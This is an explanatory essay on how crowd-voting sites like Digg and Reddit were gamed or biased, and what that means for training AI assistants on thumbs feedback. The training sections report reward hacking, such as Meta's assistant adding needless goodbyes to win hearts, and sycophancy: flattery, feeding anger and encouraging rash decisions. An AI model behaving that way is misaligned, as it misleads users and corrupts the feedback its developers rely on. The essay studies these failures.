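# Lessons from gamed crowd-rating sites for training AI assistants on thumbs feedback

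## How does a vote become a ranking, and how does a thumb change a model?

A crowd-rating site is a website that ranks or promotes content by adding up its users' votes or ratings. On sites such as Slashdot, Digg and Reddit, users submit links or write comments, other users vote on them, and software turns the votes into an order. A few items reach a front page that many people read, and most of the rest go unnoticed. Because a place on that page brings attention, people have tried hard to win one by vote manipulation, which means buying, automating or coordinating votes to change a ranking. The sites have also had trouble with honest votes.

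AI companies now collect similar feedback. ChatGPT, for example, offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with its answers. Thumbs feedback means any optional one-tap reaction like this, including the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can put on a message. The companies train models on these taps and use them to decide which version of a model to release. Although votes and thumbs look alike on the screen, software uses them very differently, so any lesson from the voting sites has to hold despite that difference.

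### From votes to an order

The obvious score is net votes, or upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, ordered answers this way by default (Stack Overflow, *Alternate Sorting Orders*, 2009). Net votes are easy to understand, but they favour whatever gets the most traffic. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Evan Miller, 2009) compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. A larger share of the first item's ratings are positive (60 per cent against 55), yet the second ranks higher because it has 1,000 net votes to the first's 200.

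Net votes also take no account of age, so on a news site last month's winners would sit at the top for good. Digg handled this with a promotion rule that it kept secret. Reddit published its code, and its "hot" formula for ranking posts became the best-known formula of its kind. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it is:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

Here t is the time of posting, in seconds counted from a fixed moment in December 2005. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals that number, so 10 net votes are worth 1 unit, 100 are worth 2 and 1,000 are worth 3. The first 10 votes therefore count as much as the next 90, or the 900 after those. Posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds 1 unit, so a post from 8:30 in the evening with 10 net votes ties with a post from 8:00 that morning with 100. A post needs about 83 times as many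 net votes to tie with one made a full day later.

The formula doesn't use the current time. As Miller (2015) points out in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, a post's score doesn't need to decay, because the term t gives each new post a higher starting score than the last. A post that stops getting votes keeps its score for ever while newer posts pass it.

The logarithm gives early votes much more weight than later ones. A Reddit post started with one automatic vote, which was worth zero units. Nine more votes raised its score by one unit, the same as posting it 12.5 hours later. For a post that already had 1,000 net votes, the same nine votes were worth about three minutes. Early downvotes could have an even larger effect. *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, by the programmer mbillard, reproduces the code as it stood before a change in January 2014. In that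 version, the time term dropped out whenever net votes were zero, so one downvote on a new post cancelled the automatic upvote, set the whole score to zero and ranked the post below every post on the site with a positive balance.

The formula also ignores the total number of votes. Richard Mills, a researcher at Lancaster University who studied Reddit's voting data for his thesis, notes that a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes scores exactly the same as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, if both were posted at the same time. Miller found the same weakness by working out which ranking would best serve a reader who reloads the page at random moments, gaining one point from each new story she likes and losing one from each new story she dislikes. For a reader who visits every 5.43 hours, the best ranking is nearly Reddit's formula, but Reddit's version doesn't divide by the total number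 of votes. As a result, it leans towards posts that draw many votes of any kind.

Reddit has since replaced its published ranking formula with a proprietary one. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the site's r/popular feed every two minutes for about eleven months from March 2022 and found that recent comments helped posts rise in the feed and stay there. The old formula is still the clearest example of how a handful of votes can decide what a crowd sees.

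### Sorting by what the votes can prove

For comments, Reddit took up a different method in 2009. The share of positive votes seems a fairer measure than net votes, but it goes wrong when votes are few: an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 would beat one with 100 out of 101. Miller proposed a remedy from a 1927 paper by the statistician Edwin B. Wilson. Treat the votes so far as a sample, and ask how low the true share of positive votes could plausibly be. Then sort by that lower limit. With n votes, of which a fraction p is positive, the lower bound of the Wilson interval is:

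[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The constant z sets how cautious the formula is. The usual choice is 1.96, which corresponds to a 95 per cent interval. For a unanimous vote the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), so a comment with 5 positive votes out of 5 scores 5/8.84, or about 0.57. A comment with 90 positive votes out of 100 scores about 0.83. It ranks well above the first, despite its lower share of positive votes, because five votes are so little evidence. A unanimous comment needs 19 votes to overtake it.

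Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, introduced the method to Reddit's users with another example, which Stack Overflow quotes. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, because their bounds are about 0.62 and 0.54. Munroe added that mistakes tend to get corrected, because a comment that the formula ranks too high gets more readers, whose votes bring it down.

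Stack Overflow considered the method but had doubts about adopting it. It had far fewer votes to work with than Reddit, because few of its questions drew more than 30 answers, each user could cast only 30 votes a day, and users lost reputation points for downvoting. It also worried that people would be confused to see an answer ranked above one with a higher score. More fundamentally, Wilson's formula treats votes as a random sample of opinion. It corrects for small numbers of votes, but it counts 19 accounts under one person's control the same as 19 independent readers.

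### From thumbs to a model

An assistant's answers come from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. The developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Thumbs can enter this process at three points.

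One use of thumbs is to fit a reward model, which predicts the rating an answer would get. Its predictions then help to train or select an assistant. Usually, paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. With thumbs, a company generally gets a verdict on one answer with nothing to compare it to, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. So the reward model learns to classify answers as liked or not liked.

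*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta built a model to predict the chance that a reply will receive a heart. The team gave a fairly small language model a new final layer that outputs this probability. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Users put hearts on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the team oversampled hearted replies until they made up a tenth of the data. In nearly all cases, a label of 0 means only that nobody tapped anything, not that anyone disliked the reply.

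Once trained, the classifier can rate any number of answers that no user has seen. In Meta's set-up, the assistant wrote four answers to a prompt and training pushed it towards the one with the best score, while separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. A gentler method uses the classifier only to pick training examples. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CharacterFlywheel* for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and a model that predicts thumbs-ups was one of their selection signals. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

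Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant on the labels directly. The best-known method is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each rated answer, the method first measures how much more probable the answer has become under the model in training than under the model it started from. Call the logarithm of that ratio r. It then compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and training tries to raise this value:

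σ(β(r − z₀)) for a liked answer, σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a disliked one

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon it levels off. Training aims to make liked answers more probable than the general drift would explain, and disliked answers less probable. If the model makes liked answers more probable through a blunt change that affects everything, the reference point z₀ rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what is particular to the liked answers.

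Because of this levelling-off, an example that the model already fits very well, or one that contradicts it very strongly, hardly changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partial protection against wrong labels, which matters when the ratings come from the public. They concede that the method may also ignore hard but correct examples. In their tests, KTO matched or beat the leading pair-based method on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one model, it still did so after they discarded up to 90 per cent of the good examples. However, they made their labels by splitting up existing research datasets of comparisons, so the result shows that a model can learn from isolated yes-or-no labels but is little evidence of whether ordinary users' taps make good ones.

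According to Williams and colleagues, a company would in practice release a model, collect conversations with thumbs attached, train the model on them with KTO, then release the new model and repeat the process.

The last use, A/B testing, involves no training. A company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. Nie and colleagues ran such a test for every model update, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on each version for a week, and judged the result by how many people chatted and how much. OpenAI lists thumbs among the measures it looks at before a launch, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company that keeps releasing whichever version gets more thumbs-up will shift its assistant towards answers that get them, even if it never trains on the ratings. The choice can rest on few ratings, since at a rate of one heart per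 thousand messages, a million prompts per version yield roughly a thousand hearts.

A reward model can also replace part of the test. Han and colleagues used theirs to score the answers of ten model versions to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts. They proposed holding back any version that scored badly. But the ten versions had not been trained to win hearts, and the reward model may predict less well for a model trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

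This problem is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. For example, Meta's assistant began saying goodbye too often because users tend to put a heart on the message that ends a pleasant chat. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Besides flattery, OpenAI includes validating a user's doubts, feeding anger and encouraging rash decisions. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking when agreement earns thumbs-ups, but a model can also get approval without agreeing with anyone, as the needless goodbyes show.

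### Where the two systems part

A post can gather thousands of votes, while a chatbot's answer usually has one possible rater, the person who asked. Many posts get far fewer, though. In Reddit's records for March 2009, Mills counted 3,446,522 votes on 352,902 posts, just under ten each, and nearly half of the posts never got beyond their automatic vote. But the posts that mattered had many voters, with 5,997 votes for the top post, and in a crowd that size other votes may cancel a foolish or dishonest one. Nobody can outvote the single rater of a private answer, and for one positive vote out of one, the Wilson bound is 0.21, too low to be useful. Any pooling has to happen later, inside the reward model or the training run, where thumbs on similar answers add up. That might dilute a bad rating among a million others, but on a rare subject all the ratings might come from a few people.

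Votes reorder posts that people have already written, whereas training on thumbs changes the model that writes the answers. A bad ranking hides a good post, but a reader can still find it by sorting the page another way. When thumbs make one style of answer more likely, everyone who uses the assistant gets more of it, including the great majority who never rated anything, and even on questions that no rater asked. Writers on a voting site also adapt to what wins votes, but each of them decides whether to do so.

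A site can recompute a post's rank with every vote, so a ranking mistake may last an hour. A mistake in a model lasts at least until the company changes the model. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. But a company can examine a whole model before releasing it and can withdraw it afterwards, whereas no site could inspect every post in advance.

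Later voters on the sites could often see earlier votes, both as a number beside the post and through the post's position on the page. Mills estimated from data for August and September 2012 that a post in Reddit's world news section gained about 0.03 upvotes a minute while it was on the page for new submissions, and about 15 a minute once it reached the front page. Much of that gap is due to the front page's larger audience, but early votes helped a post reach that audience and so helped bring in later votes. Thumbs are private, so someone rating an answer sees no tally and can't follow the majority. Earlier ratings can still influence that person more slowly, because the answer may come from a model that other people's thumbs have already shaped.

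Keeping vote data private hinders both cheats and the outsiders who try to catch them. Reddit blurred its public counts of upvotes and downvotes, while keeping the net score accurate, so that the owner of a voting bot couldn't tell whether the site had stopped counting the bot's votes. A person who rates chatbot answers in bad faith has even less information, and may wait months for a new model without knowing whether the ratings had any effect. Outsiders could also collect Reddit's public figures and look for strange patterns, as Mills did with posts every half hour, but only the company that runs an assistant can check its thumbs feedback this way.

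## How was Digg's front page captured, and why did its relaunch fail in 2026?

Digg listed the name of everyone who had voted for a story, in the order they voted, so readers could look for odd patterns. In April 2006 a blogger posted screenshots of two stories with the same 16 voters in the same order. Kevin Rose, who had started the site in 2004, was one of the voters. That September another user reported that members of Digg's official Top 30 had voted for many of the stories that had recently done well.

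Bokardo's *Digg's Design Dilemma*, a blog post from the same month, offers an innocent explanation for what looked like a conspiracy. Digg had a page that showed what a user's friends had just voted for, newest first. The top users were all friends on the site, and if they kept refreshing that page they would vote for the same stories within minutes of each other.

### Getting out of the queue

Digg's users voted for a submitted link by "digging" it and against it by "burying" it. New links went into an "upcoming" queue, and each day Digg's software promoted a few of them to the front page. David Cohn, a journalism student who ranked 43rd among Digg's 600,000 contributors, wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* around the end of 2006 that a front-page story could send a site 10,000 to 15,000 extra visitors. Digg had only 180,000 registered users in March 2006, according to CNNMoney's *How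 Digg.com is democratizing the news* (2006), so a front-page spot was quickly becoming more valuable.

Digg kept its promotion rule secret, but *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2008) describes its outline. Promotion depended on a story's votes in its first 24 hours, including their number and how fast they came. In data from June 2006, every front-page story had at least 43 votes and no story in the queue had more than 42. A stranger would have found 43 votes hard to get because newer submissions pushed a story off the first page of the queue after roughly 8 to 15 minutes. One or two new stories arrived every minute, and each page held 15.

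Users could get around this through friends. Any user could list another as a friend and then see what that person had submitted, commented on or voted for in the past 48 hours. Lerman and Galstyan use "fan" for the user who does the listing. A submitter's fans could see a new story at once, and each vote made it visible to that voter's fans too. As on Reddit, early votes largely decided whether most people would ever see a story.

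Lerman and Galstyan studied what could be learned about a story from those early votes. On 30 June 2006 they copied the records of about 200 recently promoted stories from Digg's technology section, including the names of over 16,600 voters. In February 2008 they collected the final vote counts and lists of the voters' fans, leaving out fans who had joined since June 2006. They counted how many of each story's early votes were "in-network", meaning cast by a fan of the submitter or of an earlier voter. For 30 per cent of the stories, at least half of the first ten votes were in-network.

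Stories that got more of their first six, ten or 20 votes from inside the network tended to finish with fewer votes. Lerman and Galstyan called a story interesting if it reached 520 votes. Many front-page stories from the best-connected users fell short of that, while almost all of those from poorly connected users passed it. One exception, from a user with few fans, got only 185 votes. Rose, who had more fans than anyone else on the site, had voted for it early.

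Their explanation is that a story with wide appeal spreads among many people who don't know each other, whereas one with narrow appeal spreads only from fan to fan. The sample also contained only stories that had already reached the front page. An unknown user's story had to be unusually good to get that far, so its later success isn't surprising. That selection effect is itself a sign of the problem, because it means fans' votes had lowered the bar for well-connected users.

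Lerman and Galstyan also tried to use this pattern to predict which stories would reach the threshold. They trained a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions that software learns from examples, on how many of each story's first ten votes were in-network and how many fans its submitter had. In cross-validation, which tests each story on a tree trained without it, the method classified 174 of 207 stories correctly. They then tried it on 48 stories from the queue, all by top-100 users, and it classified 36 correctly. But only five of the 48 reached the threshold, so a rule that predicted none would reach it would have got 43 right.

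Digg itself promoted 14 of those 48 stories, and five became popular. The tree would have picked seven of the 14, and four of those became popular. The tree's success rate was therefore 57 per cent against Digg's 36, but with so few stories this is weak evidence that it would have run the front page better. The pattern in the 200 promoted stories is better evidence that many votes from friends are a poor guide to what everyone else will like.

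### The power users

According to Cohn, the top 100 contributors supplied more than half of the front page each day. Lerman and Galstyan found that the top 30 or so users had submitted 35 per cent of the more than 15,000 front-page stories that came from the top 1,000. Most of this was the result of hard work rather than cheating. Some users spent hours a day looking for stories, and Digg itself had built the feature for following friends and encouraged people to use it.

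But Digg's top users were offered money for their influence. Netscape, which had launched a similar site, openly offered some of them $1,000 a month to work there. Other offers were secret. Derek Van Vliet, who ranked sixth, told Cohn that one site had offered him $100 for every submission he got onto the front page. Taking the money would have broken Digg's terms of service, but Jay Adelson, the chief executive, conceded that the company couldn't monitor 600,000 people. Cohn pointed out that a top Digg user, perhaps 16 years old, risked only an account by taking bribes, not a career as an editor would.

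Digg first responded in September 2006, within days of the Top 30 story. Rose announced that the promotion software would consider the "unique digging diversity" of a story's voters. Votes from people whose voting pattern looked like gaming would count for less, so their stories would need support from a more varied group. Search Engine Watch's *Digg To Change System To Stem Gaming; Top Digger Quits* reported that the site's top-ranked user quit over the change. After Digg adjusted the software again in November, Cohn found it a bit harder to reach the front page, but he noted that earlier changes hadn't solved the problem.

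A post on Bokardo had predicted that each new rule would lead to new gaming and then another rule, because Digg's design encouraged gaming. Digg ranked its users, publicly showed who had voted for what, and let people vote on a summary without opening the story. The post recommended hiding much of the ranking and voting information so that people would make up their own minds.

In February 2007 Digg dropped its public list of top users. According to Tom's Hardware, Rose said that the people on it weren't necessarily to blame for the cheating, but the list had made it easy for vote buyers to find and contact them. Removing it probably made this only slightly less convenient. A year later Lerman and Galstyan could still collect voters' names and lists of their fans from the site, and the top three submitters were easy to find because they hosted a podcast about Digg.

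### Votes for sale

A buyer didn't need famous users. A service called User/Submitter offered ordinary Digg users 50 cents for every three stories they voted for, and charged its customers $20 a story plus $1 a vote. At those prices, buying all 43 votes a story needed in June 2006 would have cost $63.

For an article that *Wired* published in 2007, the journalist Annalee Newitz set up a deliberately dull blog and paid the service User/Submitter a couple of hundred dollars for votes. The blog reached Digg's front page, Newitz recalled in the San Francisco Bay Guardian's *The users are revolting* (2008). Ingram objected in *Wired's Digg slam is offside* that *Wired*'s parent company also owned a major competitor of Digg, which gave the magazine an interest in embarrassing it. That is a fair complaint about motives, but the blog still reached the front page. A bigger limitation is that Newitz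 bought votes for only one blog, which proves that it was possible to buy a place but doesn't show how often anyone did.

Thousands of users also organised without being paid. In 2007 they filled the site with a secret code that helped unlock the copy protection on high-definition DVDs. Hollywood companies sent legal demands, and Digg at first took the posts down, but users kept posting the code until the founders gave in. Newitz described this as a popular consumer protest. The votes were sincere and the campaign was open, but the effect on the front page was the same as if one group had seized it.

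Digg made its most contentious change in January 2008, when it made it harder for groups that habitually voted together to get stories onto the front page. Rose explained that a story now needed "diversity in Digging activity", which would show that a large variety of people would like it. Search Engine Land's *Digg Updates Algorithm* reports that on the first day, one story from a well-known submitter reached the front page only after 156 votes, when fewer than 100 would have been enough a week earlier.

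The heaviest submitters were furious. The hosts of the podcast held an emergency broadcast and prepared to call for a boycott until the following Monday, and Rose and Adelson phoned in at 11 p.m. to defend the change. Cohn, known on the site as Digidave, started a petition that drew 79 responses by the next morning. He complained that the community had never fully controlled the rules of the game it was playing. BetaNews' *Digg overhauls its definition of 'popular' articles* (2008) quotes another user, who thought that a story's place should depend on "the most diggs, period".

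That last objection has some force, because software that discounts votes from people who often agree will discount friends with the same honest tastes along with paid accomplices. Since the rule was secret, users couldn't find out which votes Digg had marked down or why. But counting every vote equally had given a few dozen people much of the front page. Digg kept the new software and offered town hall meetings where users could question its developers.

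Vote sellers stayed in business after the change. In March 2009 the Los Angeles Times' *USocial CEO* profiled uSocial, a company with about a dozen employees that charged $105 to $200 for 100 to 250 votes. Its price of roughly 80 cents to a dollar a vote was close to User/Submitter's more than two years earlier, so Digg's defences don't seem to have made votes much harder to supply. Digg had sent uSocial a cease-and-desist letter the previous December. Leon Hill, uSocial's founder, admitted breaking Digg's terms but lived in Australia and called the letter a scare tactic. He also said Digg hadn't banned a single uSocial account in the three months since he had perfected his software. Hill had a commercial reason to say this, and at least one of his other claims was false, according to the Mormon Church, which denied ever having been a client.

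### The Digg Patriots

While paid services tried to push stories up, a group of conservative users called the Digg Patriots spent much of its effort pushing stories down. They set up a private mailing list in May 2009 because they thought liberals dominated the site. When a member spotted a new link that seemed liberal, they sent it to the list and asked the others to bury it. Members also used the list to organize votes for each other's submissions.

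Someone leaked the Patriots' emails in August 2010, so the group is far better documented than most of its kind. Chris Peterson, in *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, reviewed nearly 13,000 messages from 11 months and counted almost 7,000 targeted links. That count understates the group's activity, since one member alone dugg 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, about 150 a day. She also submitted more than 1,600 links, and a fifth of those reached the front page with help from her allies.

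The group also manipulated the other signals that Digg's software used. Comments helped a story rise, so members told each other not to argue under liberal stories and tried to bait liberals into arguing under conservative ones. To get more early votes, members recruited "mutuals", outsiders who agreed to follow and be followed. Members tracked how quickly each mutual voted for their submissions and dropped the slow ones.

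One member wrote that he chose friends by their statistics and not by their politics. This may also have helped the Patriots, because Digg's software would probably treat a group of voters who otherwise had little in common as diverse. In June 2010 another member passed on the example of a user who often reached the front page because he had more than 90 friends who voted early. So two and a half years after the revolt, friends' votes could still carry a story to the front page, though they took more effort to arrange.

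Some of the best-known claims about the Patriots come from an opponent, a progressive blogger who called himself OleOleOlson. He joined the list undercover and published his findings on AlterNet on 5 August 2010. He reported that within one to three hours the group could bury more than 90 per cent of the stories liberal users submitted, a figure that PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content* repeats. He also said that members broke Digg's rules by running several accounts each and creating new ones after bans. Gawker's *Is Digg Being Hijacked by a Right-Wing Fringe Group?* found the report convincing but noted that conservatives had made similarly convincing claims about left-wing groups.

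Peterson's reading of the emails confirms the co-ordination, but the 90 per cent figure is much less certain. Digg's public tools couldn't reliably show whether users had buried a story, and most submissions never left the queue anyway, so a liberal story could disappear without the Patriots burying it. Still, the emails quoted in the exposé show why the tactic took little effort. In one exchange, members celebrated burying a story about ten minutes after the call went out, when it had just five votes in its favour. They only had to outvote the handful of people who had found the story by then, not Digg's audience of some 30 million a month.

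Peterson also takes the Patriots' defence seriously. If everyone votes independently and most voters are liberal, liberal stories will fill the front page and the minority's stories will hardly appear. The Patriots saw themselves as getting out the vote. That might justify promoting conservative stories, but it's a poor defence of burying, which kept other people from seeing a story.

### The redesign

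Digg responded mildly to AlterNet's exposé, partly because it was about to remove the bury button. Digg v4, the new version of the site, launched on 25 August 2010, less than three weeks after the exposé. It replaced the bury button with a "hide" button, and if enough people hid a story, a moderator would check whether it broke the rules. According to Know Your Meme, Rose said this had stopped the bury brigades.

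Digg's removal of the users' only way to vote against a story may well have worked as intended, but it did nothing about groups that pushed stories up. One of the site's power users found that six publishers and the broadcaster Leo Laporte dominated the front page over three days. Rose replied that this resulted from "the users' diggs". He may have been right, but users could now only vote for stories, and many complained that Digg had shifted its emphasis from users to publishers.

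Users then protested by using Digg's own voting to fill its front page with links to Reddit. Ingram wrote that Reddit seemed to gain significant momentum from the redesign, partly because of that protest. *User-driven discontent*, a post from the time, describes an "ongoing exodus" to Reddit and other rivals, and lists bugs, slowdowns and missing features among the complaints.

Digg's traffic had been slipping before the August 2010 redesign, and many people who had once shared links there were probably doing so on Twitter instead. But the redesign gave Digg's most active users a reason to leave together, and they had somewhere similar to go. Farquhar (2026), in *Digg v4 and lessons not learned*, attributes too much of the decline to one event by blaming the redesign for wiping out 90 per cent of Digg's value and users in six weeks. Digg had 40 million monthly users at its peak, according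 to Fortune (2025), but its owners sold it off in pieces in 2012.

### The relaunch

In 2025 Rose bought Digg back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Digiday's *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian teams with Kevin Rose to resurrect Digg* reported that they planned to use AI to improve moderation. The new site opened as a public beta on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later, according to TechSpot (2026).

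Justin Mezzell, the chief executive, explained the closure in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers had noticed that links from Digg could still help a website rank higher on Google. Automated accounts and AI agents arrived within hours of the launch. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough. He argued that without trust in the votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

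Mezzell's second reason was that Digg hadn't found "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people want. He conceded that the company had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities and how hard it was to get them to bring their friends along. He said that as an alternative to the big sites, Digg was in "a race we were never going to win". The company's post on X, which the Daily Dot quotes, also attributed the cuts to a lack of product-market fit.

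A company might rather blame bots than a shortage of users, because bots sound less like its own fault. Reddit also has to deal with bots, and it stayed open. Mezzell gave no figures for how many votes were fake, how many real people voted, or how often spam reached the top of the page. The number of banned accounts doesn't include the bots that Digg missed.

The two reasons probably made each other worse. A thousand fake votes would swamp a page where only a few hundred people vote, but would hardly matter on one with a hundred thousand voters. Digg's old name offered spammers the kind of reward they could expect from a big site, but it had only as many honest voters as a new one. Real users who found the rankings full of spam had little reason to stay, and each one who left made the remaining votes easier to swamp. Bots may explain why the beta failed so fast, but by Mezzell's account Digg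 would have struggled to win people over from established sites even without bots.

Digg came back again in May 2026 as an AI news aggregator, with Rose as chief executive. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, with Sam Altman of OpenAI at the top of the list. A spammer wouldn't get onto that list by opening thousands of Digg accounts. But Digg built the list from connections on X, so influence again starts with who is connected to whom. Rose also didn't explain how the new site would keep bots out.

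## How do votes go wrong when nobody cheats?

Even if Digg had blocked every bot and paid vote, its front page would still have depended on how honest people vote. Honest voters can see what others have voted for, they often judge a link by its headline, and many of them rarely vote. Some of the errors this causes affect one post at a time, and others build up over years. Voter drift is a change over time in who votes and what they reward, without any cheating. Content drift is a change over time in what people produce as they adapt to what gets votes.

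### Following the first vote

A comment with a high score may simply be good, or it may have had a lucky first vote that later voters followed. Voting records alone can't show which, because both histories end in the same score. In *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor addressed this problem with an experiment on a site much like Reddit, which they can't name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to get a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote. Because the assignment was random, quality couldn't explain a later difference between the groups.

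According to MIT News, a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely than one with no fake vote to get an upvote from the next person who saw it. Its final score was 25 per cent higher on average, and it was 30 per cent more likely to end up with a very high score.

Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Aral attributes this to people being more sceptical of others' negative opinions than of their positive ones. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, wondered whether the site's users were unusually positive. If so, a downvote would have looked out of place, and a harsher crowd might have left it uncorrected.

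Taylor writes that the fake votes brought in more votes. The same groups of users also gave a different share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Taylor and his co-authors found little evidence that a fake upvote attracted mainly positive people. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news. The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

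This site listed comments purely by time, as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out, so a fake vote changed a comment's score but not its position. On Reddit, a vote changes both. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) cast random votes on Reddit posts. One upvote raised the final score by 11.02 per cent on average and made a score of 2,000 or more 24.6 per cent more likely. One downvote lowered the final score by 5.15 per cent, so this time the crowd didn't fully correct it. The most likely reason is that a downvoted post moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote.

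More recent work has tried to separate the effect of the displayed vote count from that of position on the page. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) observes that earlier methods for correcting helpfulness votes could account for one or the other but not both. *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment with random upvotes on Stack Overflow, makes this entanglement a central subject, because an upvote there may bring a question answers and attention that it would not otherwise have had.

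Language models can't yet replace human voters in experiments on how early votes affect later ones. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model played readers of a comment about longer library hours during exams. The comment started at −1, 0 or +1. The model had learned that a first upvote should bring more upvotes, but all its simulated readers upvoted whatever the starting score, so the final scores were 11, 12 and 13.

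Visible comments can also sway a crowd. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people in the United States. Compared with no comments, hostile comments raised reactions, further comments and clicks by 15 to 43 per cent, while supportive ones had little effect. More activity doesn't mean more approval, because a Facebook reaction can be an angry one, so this result need not contradict Muchnik and colleagues' result. In a separate survey experiment, similar hostile comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation.

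### Voting on the headline

Public voting records don't show whether a voter opened the link. To find out, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 registered Reddit users who agreed to install a browser extension (*Consumers and Curators*, 2017). For a year from August 2015, the extension logged every click, page load and vote they made on the site while signed in.

The participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of the time without first opening the content or the comments. Nearly a third of voters looked first less than a fifth of the time, and only about 17 per cent did so at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were no more careless than occasional ones. Glenski and colleagues conclude that votes probably depend heavily on a post's title.

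The 73 per cent figure may overstate the carelessness a little, since someone who had already read an article elsewhere would count as not having opened it. The participants also volunteered in response to posts on Reddit, so they may not be typical. But they knew that an extension was recording their clicks, which if anything gave them a reason to be more careful than usual.

A few people also did most of the judging. About half of the participants voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the site. Participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, and they changed the sort order on only 3 per cent of page loads. A post that started badly therefore depended on the few people who went looking for new posts.

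Eric Gilbert's students at Georgia Tech had complained that a link they posted to Reddit would fail, and someone else would later succeed with the same link. Gilbert found that 52 per cent of the popular links he studied had failed the first time someone submitted them. He called the problem underprovision, which means that too many people rely on others to vote.

Gilbert told Nieman Lab that the timing or the choice of community might explain some of the failures, or that a later submitter might have written a better title. Most resubmitted links did have new titles, but these usually kept more than half of the original words, so any effect of the title must be subtle. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, replied that readers lose little if a link succeeds on its third try, and that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Gilbert's data can't settle that claim because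 they include only links that eventually became popular, and so would miss a remarkable link that failed once and nobody reposted.

Gilbert had studied only r/pics, a large section of Reddit for pictures. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, looked at every post on the site from August 2014. He found that about 52 per cent never rose above their automatic first vote, which coincidentally matches Gilbert's figure for something else. His label "ignored" is too strong, because it includes posts that people saw and voted down, some of which surely deserved it. More usefully, a reader extended his analysis back to 2008 and found that the ignored share fell from about 75 per cent in Reddit's early years to about half, then stayed there while the site kept growing. New users brought more posts to vote on as well as more votes.

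### What is quickest to judge

If people vote after a glance, posts that they can judge at a glance have an advantage. Paul Graham, who started the link-sharing site Hacker News, made this argument in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (Graham, 2009). He wrote that a reader has to do some work to decide whether a new proof deserves an upvote, less for an amusing cartoon, and none for a rant with a rallying cry for a title, because people upvote it without reading it. He concluded that on a site where users vote on news, "the links that are easiest to judge will take over" unless someone takes specific measures to stop them, and he called this the Fluff Principle.

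A cartoon can outrank a long article even if nobody prefers cartoons. Suppose 1,000 people scroll past both. A hundred upvote the cartoon on the spot. Thirty open the article, and ten finish it and come back to upvote it. Those ten may have got far more from the article than the hundred got from the cartoon, but an upvote doesn't record how much someone liked a post. If both were posted at the same time, Reddit's old formula would have ranked the cartoon well above the article. The article's votes also arrive later, when newer posts may already have pushed it down the page.

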